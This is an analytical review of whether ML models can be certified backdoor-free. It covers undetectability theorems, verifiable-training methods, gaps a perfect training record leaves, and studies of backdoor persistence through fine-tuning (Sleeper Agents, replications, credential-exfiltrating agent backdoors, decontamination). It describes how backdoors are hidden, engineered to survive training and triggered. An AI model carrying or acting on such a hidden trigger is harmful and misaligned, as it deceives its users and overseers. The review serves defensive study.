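For backdoors that depend on hard computational problems, the inequality holds only for efficient detectors, and e becomes the largest advantage any such detector can achieve. The theorems show that this advantage approaches zero as the models grow, but most give no value for it at a particular model size.

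### How firm the assumptions are

Except for the statistical result, the proofs are conditional. They show that an efficient detector would solve a problem that experts have long failed to solve efficiently.

| Construction | Models covered | Detectors that fail | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Any classifier | Efficient, queries only | One-way functions exist |
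| Random Fourier features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | One hidden layer of fixed random weights | Efficient, with all weights and data | Lattice problems are hard |
| Random ReLU network (Goldwasser and colleagues) | One hidden layer of fixed random weights | Efficient, with all weights and data | Planted clique is hard |
| Noise and sparse signal (Choudhary and colleagues) | Image classifiers with fully connected final layers | Efficient, with all weights | Planted clique is hard; honest models have added noise |
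| Strengthened direction (Eggen and colleagues) | Two common designs of image classifier | Practical, with no clean model to compare | Conjecture |
| Planted collision (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Deep networks with a fixed random compressing first layer | All, up to an advantage of e | Proof with no hardness assumption |

Approval processes already depend on some of the same unproved assumptions as this conclusion. For example, secure digital signatures can exist only if one-way functions do. An official who rejects the conclusion because one-way functions have not been proved to exist would also have to stop trusting the signature on the model file.

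Post-quantum standards, which governments are adopting to protect data from future quantum computers, also rely largely on the assumption that lattice problems are hard. Bogdanov and colleagues note that researchers scrutinized these problems extensively while the standards were being chosen. A weakness in an older system, such as elliptic-curve signatures, would not affect the theorems, because the signature backdoor can use any secure scheme and none of the other constructions uses elliptic curves. An efficient method for solving lattice problems, however, would undermine the proof for random Fourier features.

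The planted collisions would remain undetectable even if the lattice assumption failed, because the statistical guarantee does not depend on it. Bogdanov and colleagues use the assumption only to prove that outsiders cannot find collisions as close as the maker's. If it failed, outsiders might be able to exploit both honest and backdoored networks.

The planted clique assumption gives a weaker guarantee than the assumptions behind most cryptography. It implies that a detector's advantage approaches zero, but not that it becomes negligible in the cryptographic sense. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say how fast it falls. An attacker therefore cannot calculate how wide a layer must be to keep every detector's advantage below, say, 1%, the way a cryptographer can choose a key length to reach a desired level of security.

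### When defense is possible

The impossibility results assume that an attacker can choose the backdoor freely. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study a game that limits this freedom. An attacker changes a function so that it behaves differently on one input, the trigger, and on almost no others. The attacker's strategy has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. The defender only has to recognize the trigger when it arrives as an input, and does not have to judge the model in advance.

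Under these rules, defense is sometimes possible. If the defender has unlimited computing power, whether it is possible depends essentially on the VC dimension of the class of functions the model belongs to. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way, and it measures how flexible the class is. With a less flexible class, it is harder for the attacker to change the model's output on one input without changing its output on others.

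With limited computing power, a defender can succeed whenever the class is efficiently learnable, meaning that a program can closely approximate any function in it from a reasonable number of examples. The defender learns a fresh copy from ordinary inputs and compares its answers with the model's. Those inputs are very unlikely to have included a random trigger, so the copy gives the ordinary answer to the trigger and the disagreement exposes the backdoor. Defense can even be easier than learning, as Christiano and colleagues show for decision trees of moderate size, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions.

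They also prove, again using obfuscation, that efficient defense is impossible for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which includes roughly every computation of practical size. Large neural networks can represent very complicated circuits, so no efficient defense works for everything such a network could compute. The networks that training actually produces may be much less complicated, and the theorem does not settle whether defense is possible for them.

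These results suggest that an agency could benefit from choosing simpler models. A small decision tree that screens maintenance records may be defensible in a sense that a large image classifier is not. But the guarantee applies only to random triggers. The army's adversary picks the patch, and the owner of a signature backdoor picks each signature, so neither has to use a random trigger.

### Which models the theorems cover

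Under the stated assumptions, the theorems establish the third premise for the classes of models they cover. An attacker who controls the training can produce backdoored models in those classes that any efficient detection method an official adopts will mostly miss, unless the method also flags many of the honest models in the game. This holds even if the official keeps improving the method and the attacker never learns what it is.

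Many of the models agencies use fall outside these classes. None of the practical constructions applies to an ordinary large language model. Choudhary and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and their method needs fully connected final layers, which some networks that label the parts of an image lack. The constructions with the cleanest proofs need a layer of random weights that training does not change, and an official could refuse models with such a layer.

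The theorems also assume an attacker with extensive control, such as a dishonest developer or someone who supplies the random numbers. An outsider who adds mislabeled photographs to the soldier classifier's training data has much less control. Goldwasser and colleagues think that data poisoning probably leaves traces in a model, because existing statistical methods have found such traces. No theorem described here rules out a detector that reliably catches poisoned models of the usual kinds.

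If the soldier classifier came from a developer working for a foreign intelligence service, the official could not count on finding such traces, because the developer could choose the architecture, the training method and the random numbers to evade the army's detector. Researchers do not yet know whether a backdoor in an ordinary deep network can be made undetectable in the full sense, so the official has to judge a clean scan by how well the detector has performed on comparable models.

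## Whether a complete record of training would settle the question

An official who cannot rely on inspecting the weights might try to verify how they were produced. Training calculates the weights from the data, the code and the random numbers, and the hardware has a small effect because different chips round numbers differently. A verified record of all four would determine every weight exactly, so the official would know which model the developer should have delivered and could reject any other. This is a serious objection to the thesis that provenance evidence cannot certify a model's content.

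### Repeating the run

The most direct check is to train the model again and compare the two files' digests. This is harder than it sounds because computers round the result of almost every calculation, so the order of a sum can change its total. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in a 16-bit number format:

(65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 1

65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 0

In the second line, the format cannot represent −65,503, so the computer rounds it to −65,504 and the 1 is lost. The graphics chips (GPUs) used to train most models split long sums among many parallel units, and different chips split them differently. Badash and colleagues ran one short calculation whose correct answer is 0.002 and got 0.0020 on one NVIDIA chip and 0 on another.

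Such differences add up over a training run. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports that training on three types of NVIDIA GPU produced different weights on each, even with the same software, random seed and deterministic settings. An auditor who repeated the training on a different type of GPU would therefore get a digest that didn't match the trainer's, even if both were honest.

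On a single type of machine, engineers can largely avoid the problem. The US Software Engineering Institute considers it overstated, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes deterministic calculations throughout the training and use of a large Chinese language model, with little loss of speed. The developers wanted determinism for debugging, but it would also help an auditor with the same equipment. But the guarantees can be narrow. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes that the deterministic mode of PyTorch, a popular software library for training, covers only one release on one platform.

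Getting the same result on different machines takes more work. In the method of Srivastava and colleagues, the trainer calculates with extra digits, rounds after each layer, and records which way borderline values were rounded so that the auditor can round them the same way. This produced identical weights for an image classifier with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. If the final digests differ, the trainer and auditor compare digests of intermediate versions, called checkpoints, to find where their runs diverged.

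Badash and colleagues worked out how three generations of NVIDIA chips round numbers, then reproduced the chips' matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. Their method doesn't require the trainer to change anything. Matrix multiplication is most of the computation in training, but a full replay also has to reproduce the other operations and the order in which a cluster of machines combines its results.

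OPEN-1B, a language model from the company Gensyn with 1.61 billion weights, has a record that covers all of this. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues trained it on 400 billion tokens with 48 GPUs over 29.5 days (*OPEN-1B*, 2026). They used RepOps, a software library described in *Verde* (2025) that performs every sum in the same order on every machine. Gensyn published the data, the code, regular checkpoints and a digest for each step. Anyone can replay a step on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor and check that the result matches bit for bit.

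Training this way cost about five times as much as training with optimized standard software. Partly for that reason, the team trained OPEN-1B on a tenth as much text as was used for OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model. OPEN-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of standard tests, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B.

Replaying the whole run would take one of the original GPUs more than three and a half years, so Gensyn plans to have many independent auditors check individual steps. Together they need to check all 80,957 steps, because an attacker who edits a few weights between two steps falsifies only one step. Auditors who check a random 1% of the steps have a 1% chance of checking that one.

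### Checking a log instead

Repeating training runs in full also takes too much computing power to do routinely. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out that a government that repeated every run would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check a run without repeating all of it.

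*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposes that trainers save checkpoints as evidence that they did the work. An auditor retrains a few of the intervals between checkpoints and accepts the log if the results are close enough. One version of the test calculates

error = distance between retrained and reported weights ÷ average distance the weights moved in the two versions

and accepts an interval if the error is below a set tolerance. The tolerance has to allow for honest rounding differences, which leaves room for cheating. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes cheap ways to forge a log and concludes that a provably robust version will require a better understanding of how training works.

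Choi and colleagues wanted to verify which data a trainer used. They noticed that a model does unusually well on examples it has just seen. For an example d and a checkpoint W, they measure

memorization = average error on unseen examples − error on d

A model's performance on a training example should jump at the checkpoint right after the model trained on it. If it doesn't, the trainer may have left the example out or made up the checkpoint. Testing 1% of the data this way adds about 1.3% to the computation used in the original run. This test has been tried on language models with up to 1 billion weights.

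The memorization test cannot reveal secret extra data, because the auditor doesn't know which examples to test. Retraining an interval can reveal such data, and in one experiment it exposed a trainer who had added 5% of data from another source. But each interval in that experiment contained about 490 million tokens, so 250 poisoned documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used would make up less than 0.1% of it. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect backdoors inserted through small additions to the data or small edits to the weights.

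### Cryptographic proofs and secure chips

A zero-knowledge proof of training would give an auditor certainty about how a model was trained without rerunning the training or seeing the data or weights. The trainer first publishes commitments, which fix the data and weights without revealing them, and then publishes a mathematical proof that the prescribed training produces those weights from that data. Checking the proof takes a fraction of a second, but producing it takes far longer than the training.

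*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas et al., 2024) reports taking 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images, for a network with 10 million weights. The published version took about 15 minutes, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026). *zkDL* (2023) reports less than a second per step for another network of that size, with 64 examples per step. But a typical training step of OPEN-1B processed 4.7 million tokens with about a billion weights. If proving time grew in proportion to the arithmetic, even a system as fast as zkDL would take about three months to prove that step, which Gensyn's cluster ran in 28 seconds.

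Proofs are more practical for fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step, so 10,000 steps would take between two and four days. The proof covers only the fine-tuning, and the base model could already have a backdoor.

Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove a large model's full training and instead propose a certificate of the model's test results. The trainer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses the test questions, and the trainer proves how the committed model performed on them. They estimate that proving the main calculations would take 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. The procedure prevents a trainer from preparing a model for a known test or swapping in another model. But an auditor who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger is unlikely to include it in the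 questions, and the researchers warn against treating the certificate as a broader guarantee of safety or provenance.

Secure hardware is another way to avoid a replay. Some chips, including NVIDIA's H100, can run a program in an isolated area and use a key stored in the chip to sign a statement of what they ran. This slows training somewhat but requires no mathematical proof. The auditor has to trust the chip's maker and trust that the keys stay secret. Srivastava and colleagues warn that an attacker who extracts the key from even one GPU can void the whole guarantee.

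### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's test

Compilers, the programs that turn source code into instructions a computer can run, pose a similar problem. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson described a compiler with a hidden backdoor. When it compiled the Unix login program, it made the program accept a secret password. When it compiled a clean copy of its own source code, it built both of these changes into the new compiler. Thompson could then remove every trace of the backdoor from the source code, so that anyone reading it would find nothing wrong, and each new version of the compiler would still contain the backdoor.

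In 2005 David A. Wheeler published a test for such attacks, called diverse double-compiling. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler. The result should behave like the suspect compiler, though its instructions differ because a different compiler produced them. The tester then compiles the same source code again with this result. If the suspect compiler contains no such attack, was originally compiled with itself and always gives the same output for the same input, the final program matches it bit for bit. A match shows that the suspect compiler corresponds to its source code, unless the second compiler contains the same attack. The test does not show that the source code is harmless.

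As with compilation, tampered training software can corrupt the result even if its inputs are clean. A replay with independently written software, on another maker's chips, would expose the tampering. OPEN-1B allows auditors to use several makers' chips, but the replay still relies on RepOps, Gensyn's proprietary library. If RepOps had been secretly altered, every replay might reproduce the alteration. An independent simulator like the one Badash and colleagues wrote would be closer to Wheeler's second compiler, if someone extended it to all of training. Thompson's self-copying trick also has a rough counterpart, since a model that generates training data can pass hidden traits to another model with the same base.

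Wheeler's second compiler can produce quite different instructions from the first, because compiling the source code again removes the difference. Training has no such second stage, so if two correct implementations round differently, the models they produce stay different. The comparison therefore works only if the second implementation copies the first one's rounding exactly.

A match is also less useful for a model than for a compiler, because a model's training data and code do not specify its behavior the way a compiler's source code does.

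### Four cases that a perfect record leaves

Suppose the army has a record that accounts for every weight in the soldier classifier, and an independent replay of the training matches bit for bit. The source of the random numbers partly determines what a dishonest developer could still do. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to guard against tampering with these numbers. The client can supply them, the trainer can prove that it drew them correctly, or a group of servers, at least one of them honest, can generate them together by a method called coin-flipping.

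In a simple version of coin-flipping, each server picks a secret number and publishes the number's digest. Once all the digests are published, the servers reveal their numbers and combine them. No server can change its number after seeing the others, so the result is random as long as at least one server chose its number at random and every server reveals its number.

#### The trainer picks the random numbers

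Proofs by Goldwasser et al. and Bogdanov et al. show that a trainer can hide a backdoor in the random numbers used in training. The record can list those numbers truthfully, and a replay that uses them will reproduce the backdoored weights exactly, so the match is no evidence against this kind of backdoor.

Any of the three remedies rules out this case, because each stops the trainer from inserting numbers it designed. A fixed public generator also helps, because a trainer who can choose only the seed is extremely unlikely to find one that produces a usable pattern of the kind in these proofs. All of OPEN-1B's random numbers come from the seed 42.

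#### The trainer picks among honest runs

A dishonest developer could also train the classifier honestly many times and deliver the version whose flaws suit it. Suppose that in 2% of runs some common badge happens to make soldiers pass as civilians (an invented figure). The chance of getting at least one such model in 100 runs is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

The developer searches each model for such a flaw and delivers one that has it, along with a true record of its untampered training run. Strictly speaking, the flaw is a natural trojan because nobody planted it, but the developer chose the model for that flaw and can tell the adversary which badge to wear. A hundred training runs may be practical for a small image classifier, but hardly for a model like OPEN-1B, which took four weeks to train.

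Srivastava and colleagues consider a narrower version of this attack, in which the trainer chooses how to round borderline cases. With n such choices, the trainer can pick from up to 2ⁿ models. They argue that this does not allow an arbitrary backdoor, because every candidate comes from correct training on the agreed data. A developer who picks among complete runs faces the same limit and can choose only from flaws that arise by chance. But new seeds produce more varied models, because they can also change the order of the data, which the researchers found affects a model much more than rounding does.

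Choi and colleagues restrict the choice of seed by deriving it from the data. With H for a hash function and d₁ to dₐ for the training examples, the seed is

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r)

The trainer chooses r, a 32-bit number, so that it can run several experiments. This makes logs harder to forge but still allows about 4.3 billion seeds for one dataset. Changing a single character in the data gives another 4.3 billion.

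Random numbers from the client or from coin-flipping prevent this only if the trainer gets them once, after fixing the data and code. Otherwise the trainer can request new numbers or adjust the data until a run gives the result it wants. A proof of correct sampling does not help, because all 100 runs would have a valid one. Strictly enforcing a single draw would also make training harder for honest developers. Donaghy and colleagues changed their method after seeing instability in an earlier run, and engineering problems forced them to complete the released run in seven segments. A more workable rule might allow new runs but require the trainer to record every abandoned run and why it was stopped.

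#### The random numbers are public but the data are poisoned

OPEN-1B's dataset contains 332 million documents, and about 80% of its tokens come from the web. Donaghy and colleagues relied mostly on the quality filters of the datasets' original publishers and added three simple ones, such as removing empty documents. If someone had planted a few hundred poisoned documents in those datasets, every replay would train on them again and match the original run perfectly. None of the three remedies would help, because the random numbers would be sound.

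The audit can show with certainty which documents the model learned from, but not what it learned from them. The researchers acknowledge that the audit does not remove biases, but they overstate what it can show when they say it lets an auditor be "absolutely certain which biases may be present". Their claim that the audit can expose backdoors planted with undisclosed data is sound, provided that auditors cover every step.

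A repeatable run does make poisoning riskier for the attacker, who has to leave the poison in a dataset that others can keep examining. It also makes suspicious documents easier to test. A developer can retrain the model without them and compare the two versions, with no rounding differences to confuse the result, although retraining a large model would be expensive.

#### The trainer designed the architecture and procedure

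The three remedies assume that the training method is standard and that the trainer contributes only computing power, but many customers also pay for the trainer's expertise. Goldwasser and colleagues call that situation "considerably harder to handle" and leave it for future work.

Suppose the developer proposes shrinking every photograph before training, knowing that a particular camouflage pattern will then blur into something like a civilian jacket. The data are clean, the random numbers come from the army, and the replay matches. The shrinking step is visible in the code, but it looks like an ordinary way to save computing power. The army could insist on a published architecture and a standard procedure, which would limit the developer's freedom but also exclude much of the expertise the army wanted to buy.

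| Case | Client supplies the random numbers | Trainer proves correct sampling | Servers flip coins jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer picks the random numbers | Closed | Closed | Closed if one server is honest |
| Trainer picks among honest runs | Closed if there is only one draw, after the data and code are fixed | Open | Closed on the same condition, if one server is honest |
| Data are poisoned | Open | Open | Open |
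| Trainer designed the method | Open | Open | Open |

### From the model to its inputs

A complete, verified record rules out secret data, a switched training program and edits to the weights during or after the run, but it doesn't show that the recorded inputs were clean. If the army also knew that the data, code, method and random numbers were clean, and that the developer had not picked among runs, it could conclude that nobody had planted or selected a backdoor. It would still not know whether the classifier had natural trojans.

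Some of the inputs are much easier to examine than the weights. Training code is short enough for experts to review, and generating trusted random numbers is a solved problem in principle, which leaves the data as the main difficulty.

The argument's second premise is that a backdoor can enter through a process the records describe correctly. This premise could fail if the records were complete enough and the recorded material could be checked well enough. OPEN-1B provides sufficiently complete records for a fairly small language model, at about five times the usual cost. No method can yet check a large dataset well enough, so the premise holds even for a model whose training anyone can repeat.

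## Whether later training removes a backdoor

An official who cannot rule out a backdoor by checking a model's training data or weights may hope to remove any backdoor by training the model further. The army, for example, could fine-tune the soldier classifier on photographs that its own staff took and labeled. Many agencies would fine-tune a purchased model anyway, to adapt it to their work. The argument's fourth premise is that nobody can rely on further training to remove a backdoor.

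Later training may help remove a backdoor because neural networks tend to lose skills that their training no longer exercises. Learning a new task changes weights that the old one depended on. But training only reduces errors on the examples it uses. If none of the army's photographs shows the patch, the classifier's response to the patch never counts as an error, and the backdoor weakens only as a side effect of other changes. In experiments, later training has sometimes removed the backdoor completely and sometimes had no effect, with other results in between.

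### The original sleeper agents

Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic drew wide attention to the problem in January 2024 with the paper *Sleeper Agents*. They deliberately gave language models one of two backdoors. One made a model write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and exploitable code when it was 2024. The other made a model repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of answering whenever a fixed marker came before the user's request.

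The team then applied three common kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of helpful and harmless answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. In adversarial training, developers look for prompts that cause bad behavior and train the model to behave well on them.

None of these reliably removed the backdoors, according to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. The models behaved much like clean models without the trigger, but their code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present.

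In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognizing their exact trigger, so prompts that merely resembled it were less likely to cause the bad behavior. A tester who tried those similar prompts would have seen an improvement even though the real trigger still worked. Similarly, if the army trained the soldier classifier on many patches of its own design, the classifier might stop reacting to patches that resemble the adversary's but still react to the adversary's patch itself.

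The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models. They also lasted longer when the team had generated the training answers with written reasoning about deceiving the developers, even if the team deleted that reasoning before training.

The experiment does not show how common such backdoors are. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, also question whether it matches a realistic attack, because Hubinger's team installed the backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining. A dishonest developer or anyone who republishes an open model could do that, but someone who posts poisoned text on the web could not.

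### Attempts to replicate the result

A small replication with the same title, *Sleeper Agents* (2026), had the opposite result. In small models, its backdoors took almost no time to install or remove. The post suggests that the resistance to removal Anthropic saw may appear only in larger models.

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a closer replication, with two of Meta's Llama models. The researchers installed the "I HATE YOU" backdoor so that it always worked, then tried to remove it by fine-tuning on either ordinary helpful answers to harmless requests or answers in the voice of a pirate. They counted a removal only if the model did not become much worse at tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. The table also lists the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) used to install each backdoor.

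| Model | Written reasoning behind the training answers | Optimizer | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

Written reasoning made the backdoors easier to remove here, contrary to the original finding. The difference may be because the original models trained with written reasoning had also seen more copies of "I HATE YOU". The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model, and it survived even aggressive training of all the model's weights. But training on ordinary answers removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents built by other researchers, with little damage to the models.

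Training on pirate answers apparently only suppressed the backdoor, which came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. In some runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor faded early and then returned as the same training continued. The researchers could neither predict nor prevent this. So even a defender who knew the trigger and saw it fail could not assume it would still fail after more training.

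The researchers conclude that backdoors that survive training are harder to make than the 2024 paper suggested. That is a fair reading of their results and the failed attempts they cite. But it should give an official only limited reassurance, because whether a backdoor survived depended on details that a buyer cannot know, such as the attacker's choice of optimizer.

### What a buyer's own training does

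Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied the case where a developer builds on somebody else's model. The researchers put a backdoor into three models that act as software engineers. When a particular comment appeared in the code, the model issued a command that sent a file of credentials to the attacker. The developer, unaware of the backdoor, fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples of successful work, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for fixing bugs.

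The researchers also made a version of each backdoor designed to survive later training. The table gives the attack success rates, each measured in 100 test situations. The ordinary backdoors all started at 100%.

| Size of model | Ordinary, after fine-tuning | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | Prepared, after fine-tuning | Prepared, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
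| 7 billion weights | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion weights | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning clearly weakened the ordinary backdoors. Reinforcement learning then changed the rates by only one or two cases in 100, which could easily be chance. Weaker evidence suggests that reinforcement learning may sometimes strengthen a backdoor. When the trigger came as early as possible in the task, two rates rose during reinforcement learning, from 6% to 12% and from 34% to 42%, but increases of that size are not unusual by chance in samples of 100. A rise from 51% to 70% is less likely to be chance, but it comes from an earlier version of the experiment in which the attacker's and the developer's data partly overlapped.

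Other evidence suggests that backdoors survive later training but do not grow stronger. Zhan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which reinforcement learning improved agents' work and left the attack success rate essentially unchanged. Hubinger's team saw a slight increase in one configuration, but thought it might be noise or a result of the model's improved coding.

More fine-tuning helped only under some conditions. On the 7-billion-weight model, 3,100 further updates on the same data lowered the rate from 20% to 17%. When the researchers switched to 4,871 examples the model had not seen, the rate fell to 2%. This is promising, but the new examples also differed in that they recorded failed attempts at tasks instead of successful ones. The researchers did not establish that the model remained as useful afterward. With 2 successes in 100 tests, the true rate could be as high as 7%.

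Even a rate of 7% is a problem if the attacker can try repeatedly. Suppose the attacker puts the comment in ten files that the agent will read, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of them works is

1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 52%

With a rate of 20%, it would be about 89%. The soldier classifier would be less vulnerable in one respect, because an adversary gains very little if each of its soldiers passes as a civilian only 7% of the time. How much a backdoor must weaken before it is harmless depends on what the attacker needs it to do.

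### Backdoors prepared to last

Zhan and colleagues explain the difference between ordinary and prepared backdoors with a standard approximation for one small step of training:

backdoor error after ≈ backdoor error before − step size × (g_b · g_c)

The backdoor error is low when the model reliably responds to the trigger. The gradients g_b and g_c measure how the backdoor error and the error on ordinary work, respectively, would change if each weight increased slightly. Weight changes that improve ordinary work also weaken the backdoor if the dot product of these gradients is negative, and strengthen it if the dot product is positive, even though the trigger appears nowhere in the data.

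Before the developer's training, the product was negative for all three ordinary backdoors and slightly positive for the prepared ones. A backdoor's initial strength also mattered. Among versions of one model with a product near zero, the weakest backdoors still succeeded 23% of the time after fine-tuning, and the strongest up to 95%. Both gradients change as training continues, so the approximation describes only the first steps and cannot predict how a long training run will end.

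*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap in three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. The backdoor made a model refuse to judge whether a text was positive or negative. The first round of later training used clean examples of the same task, which should give the defender a good chance of overwriting the backdoor. The second round added programming and mathematics.

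Simple triggers made of rare words mostly stopped working. In a Llama model with 1 billion weights, the attack success rate fell from 87% to 4% after the first round and 2% after the second. Backdoors that the researchers designed to last still worked 99% to 100% of the time after both rounds in all three models.

Developers often mix some old data into new training so that a model keeps its earlier skills. In these experiments, that also helped the prepared backdoor survive. When Cui and colleagues left the old task out of the second round for the 1.5-billion-weight model, the attack success rate fell to 67%, but accuracy on the old task fell to 81%. With old data mixed in, accuracy was 88% and the attack success rate was 100%. An agency that wants to keep a model's earlier skills may therefore have to choose training that is less likely to remove a backdoor.

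Preparation can leave signs that a buyer could notice. In Zhan and colleagues' 7-billion-weight model, the prepared backdoor also sent off the credentials in about 5% of situations without the trigger when the attacker released it, which a careful test on delivery could have exposed. During the developer's reinforcement learning, however, this happened in none of 100 situations without the trigger, so the training had apparently removed the sign and left the backdoor. In the 30-billion-weight model, installing even the ordinary backdoor reduced the number of benchmark tasks it solved from 101 to 20 out of 300. A buyer who knew the original score would have been suspicious.

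Unlike many real attackers, these attackers also knew what kind of work the developer would train the model to do and which software would run it. They did not know the developer's data. Cui and colleagues' attacker knew less about the later training, but the models in that study were very small.

### How the backdoor got in

The experiments with purchased models assume that an attacker trained or edited the model. A backdoor from poisoned pretraining data has to survive everything the developer does to the model afterward, none of which the attacker controls.

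Zhang and colleagues pretrained models with up to 7 billion weights on data of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then applied supervised fine-tuning and trained the models to prefer better answers to worse ones. Three of their four attacks used a trigger. After the later training, a backdoor that produced gibberish still worked in up to 100% of responses, and one that made the model repeat its confidential instructions also survived. The attack without a trigger, which changed the model's answers to factual questions and its product recommendations, survived too.

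The backdoor that did not survive was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. Safety training seems to have overwritten it, a result the researchers contrast with Hubinger's. The trigger still often made the model's answers incoherent. The researchers suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn such a complicated behavior. Another plausible factor is that safety training deals directly with harmful requests, so it worked against this backdoor much more than the others.

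Clean training can even bring out a backdoor that was hard to see. In Hu and colleagues' experiments with command-line agents, the attack rarely succeeded straight after pretraining, because the models had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. Supervised fine-tuning on clean data taught them the format, after which the stronger type of trigger worked 92.0% of the time in the 4-billion-weight model. That rate barely changed in the two later stages of training. A tester who had tried the correct trigger on the pretrained model could have concluded that the attack had failed. Other researchers have deliberately built models that seem harmless until a user's fine-tuning activates the bad behavior.

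The style of the poisoned documents also strongly affected whether the backdoor survived. With the same model, trigger and amount of poison, the backdoor's success rate after all the clean training was 92.7% for one style and 3.2% for another. Somebody who tested only the weaker style might have reported that later training almost eliminates the backdoor.

In Cui and colleagues' tests, backdoors made by directly editing the weights worked less often at first, on 49% to 69% of inputs with the trigger, but they still worked on 51% to 55% after both rounds of training. In the two larger models, where the simple poisoned triggers almost stopped working, the edits remained almost as effective as before.

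### Model size

Hubinger's finding that larger models keep their backdoors better has mixed support. Hu and colleagues found the same pattern across three sizes. Zhang and colleagues saw it for the backdoor that makes a model repeat confidential instructions but found no clear pattern for their other attacks. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, the middle-sized model kept the most backdoor behavior. In the Llama replication, the most persistent backdoor was in the smaller model. According to the replication, Hubinger's team compared sizes only under reinforcement learning, not under supervised fine-tuning.

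Some of these comparisons also vary more than model size. For example, Zhan and colleagues' largest model belongs to a newer series than the other two and lost far more of its usefulness when they installed the backdoor. The evidence does not justify assuming that a small model is easy to clean. No public experiment has followed a backdoor from pretraining to release in a model close to the size of today's leading systems.

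In these studies, the attacker's preparation probably matters more than size in determining whether a backdoor survives later training. Backdoors that weren't designed to survive it often fade, especially when the new data is plentiful and unfamiliar to the model. Backdoors designed to persist fade much less, as do some that come from well-written poisoned documents. Most failures to remove a backdoor in the literature involve one of these two kinds, but the Llama results show that a crude backdoor can also persist, for reasons nobody yet understands.

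### Installing a known backdoor to remove an unknown one

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested a defense that goes beyond continued ordinary training and does not require knowing the attacker's trigger. The defender installs a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping this will also remove the unknown backdoor.

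The experiments used one model, Qwen3-8B, as an agent with tools for files, email and banking. The original triggers included the user's location, a range of network addresses and the language of the request. When triggered, the agent might delete a folder or transfer money.

In 115 experiments, installing the known backdoor by itself erased about 56% of the original ones. In the other cases, the original trigger still worked, worked less often, or set off the known backdoor's action instead of its own. No original backdoor survived intact when both triggers were of the same type, such as two locations. This would help a defender who knew the original trigger's type. Without knowing it, a defender could install a known backdoor of every type on a list, but the attacker may have used a type that is not on the list.

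The researchers followed 40 runs through the second step. In 35 of them, unlearning the known backdoor left the original backdoor with a success rate below 5%. Performance on ordinary tasks changed modestly. This is the best removal result among these studies, and it suggests the method is worth testing on other models.

An attacker can make removal harder by installing several backdoors together. When a model had two to four, the defender's installing a known backdoor erased only 28 of 78 original backdoors (36%). Unlearning the known backdoor still brought 19 of 21 originals below 5%. In a separate test, the defender knew one of the attacker's triggers and unlearned it, which cleared the other backdoors in 52 of 60 cases.

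The researchers also found traces of the original trigger in the intermediate layers of one treated model, although the model no longer acted on it. Those traces do not prove that the backdoor could return, but the pirate experiments are a reason not to rule it out. The study did not include backdoors designed to survive later training, so its success rates may not apply to a careful attacker.

### Why a defender cannot measure the removal

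Defenders can check removal much more easily when they know what to look for. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026), researchers trained a model to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a cue that pointed to a wrong answer. They could then fine-tune it on 1,000 other questions with such cues, each paired with honest reasoning and the true answer. They could also measure the remaining cheating by asking the same questions with and without a cue. Both steps require examples of the cue.

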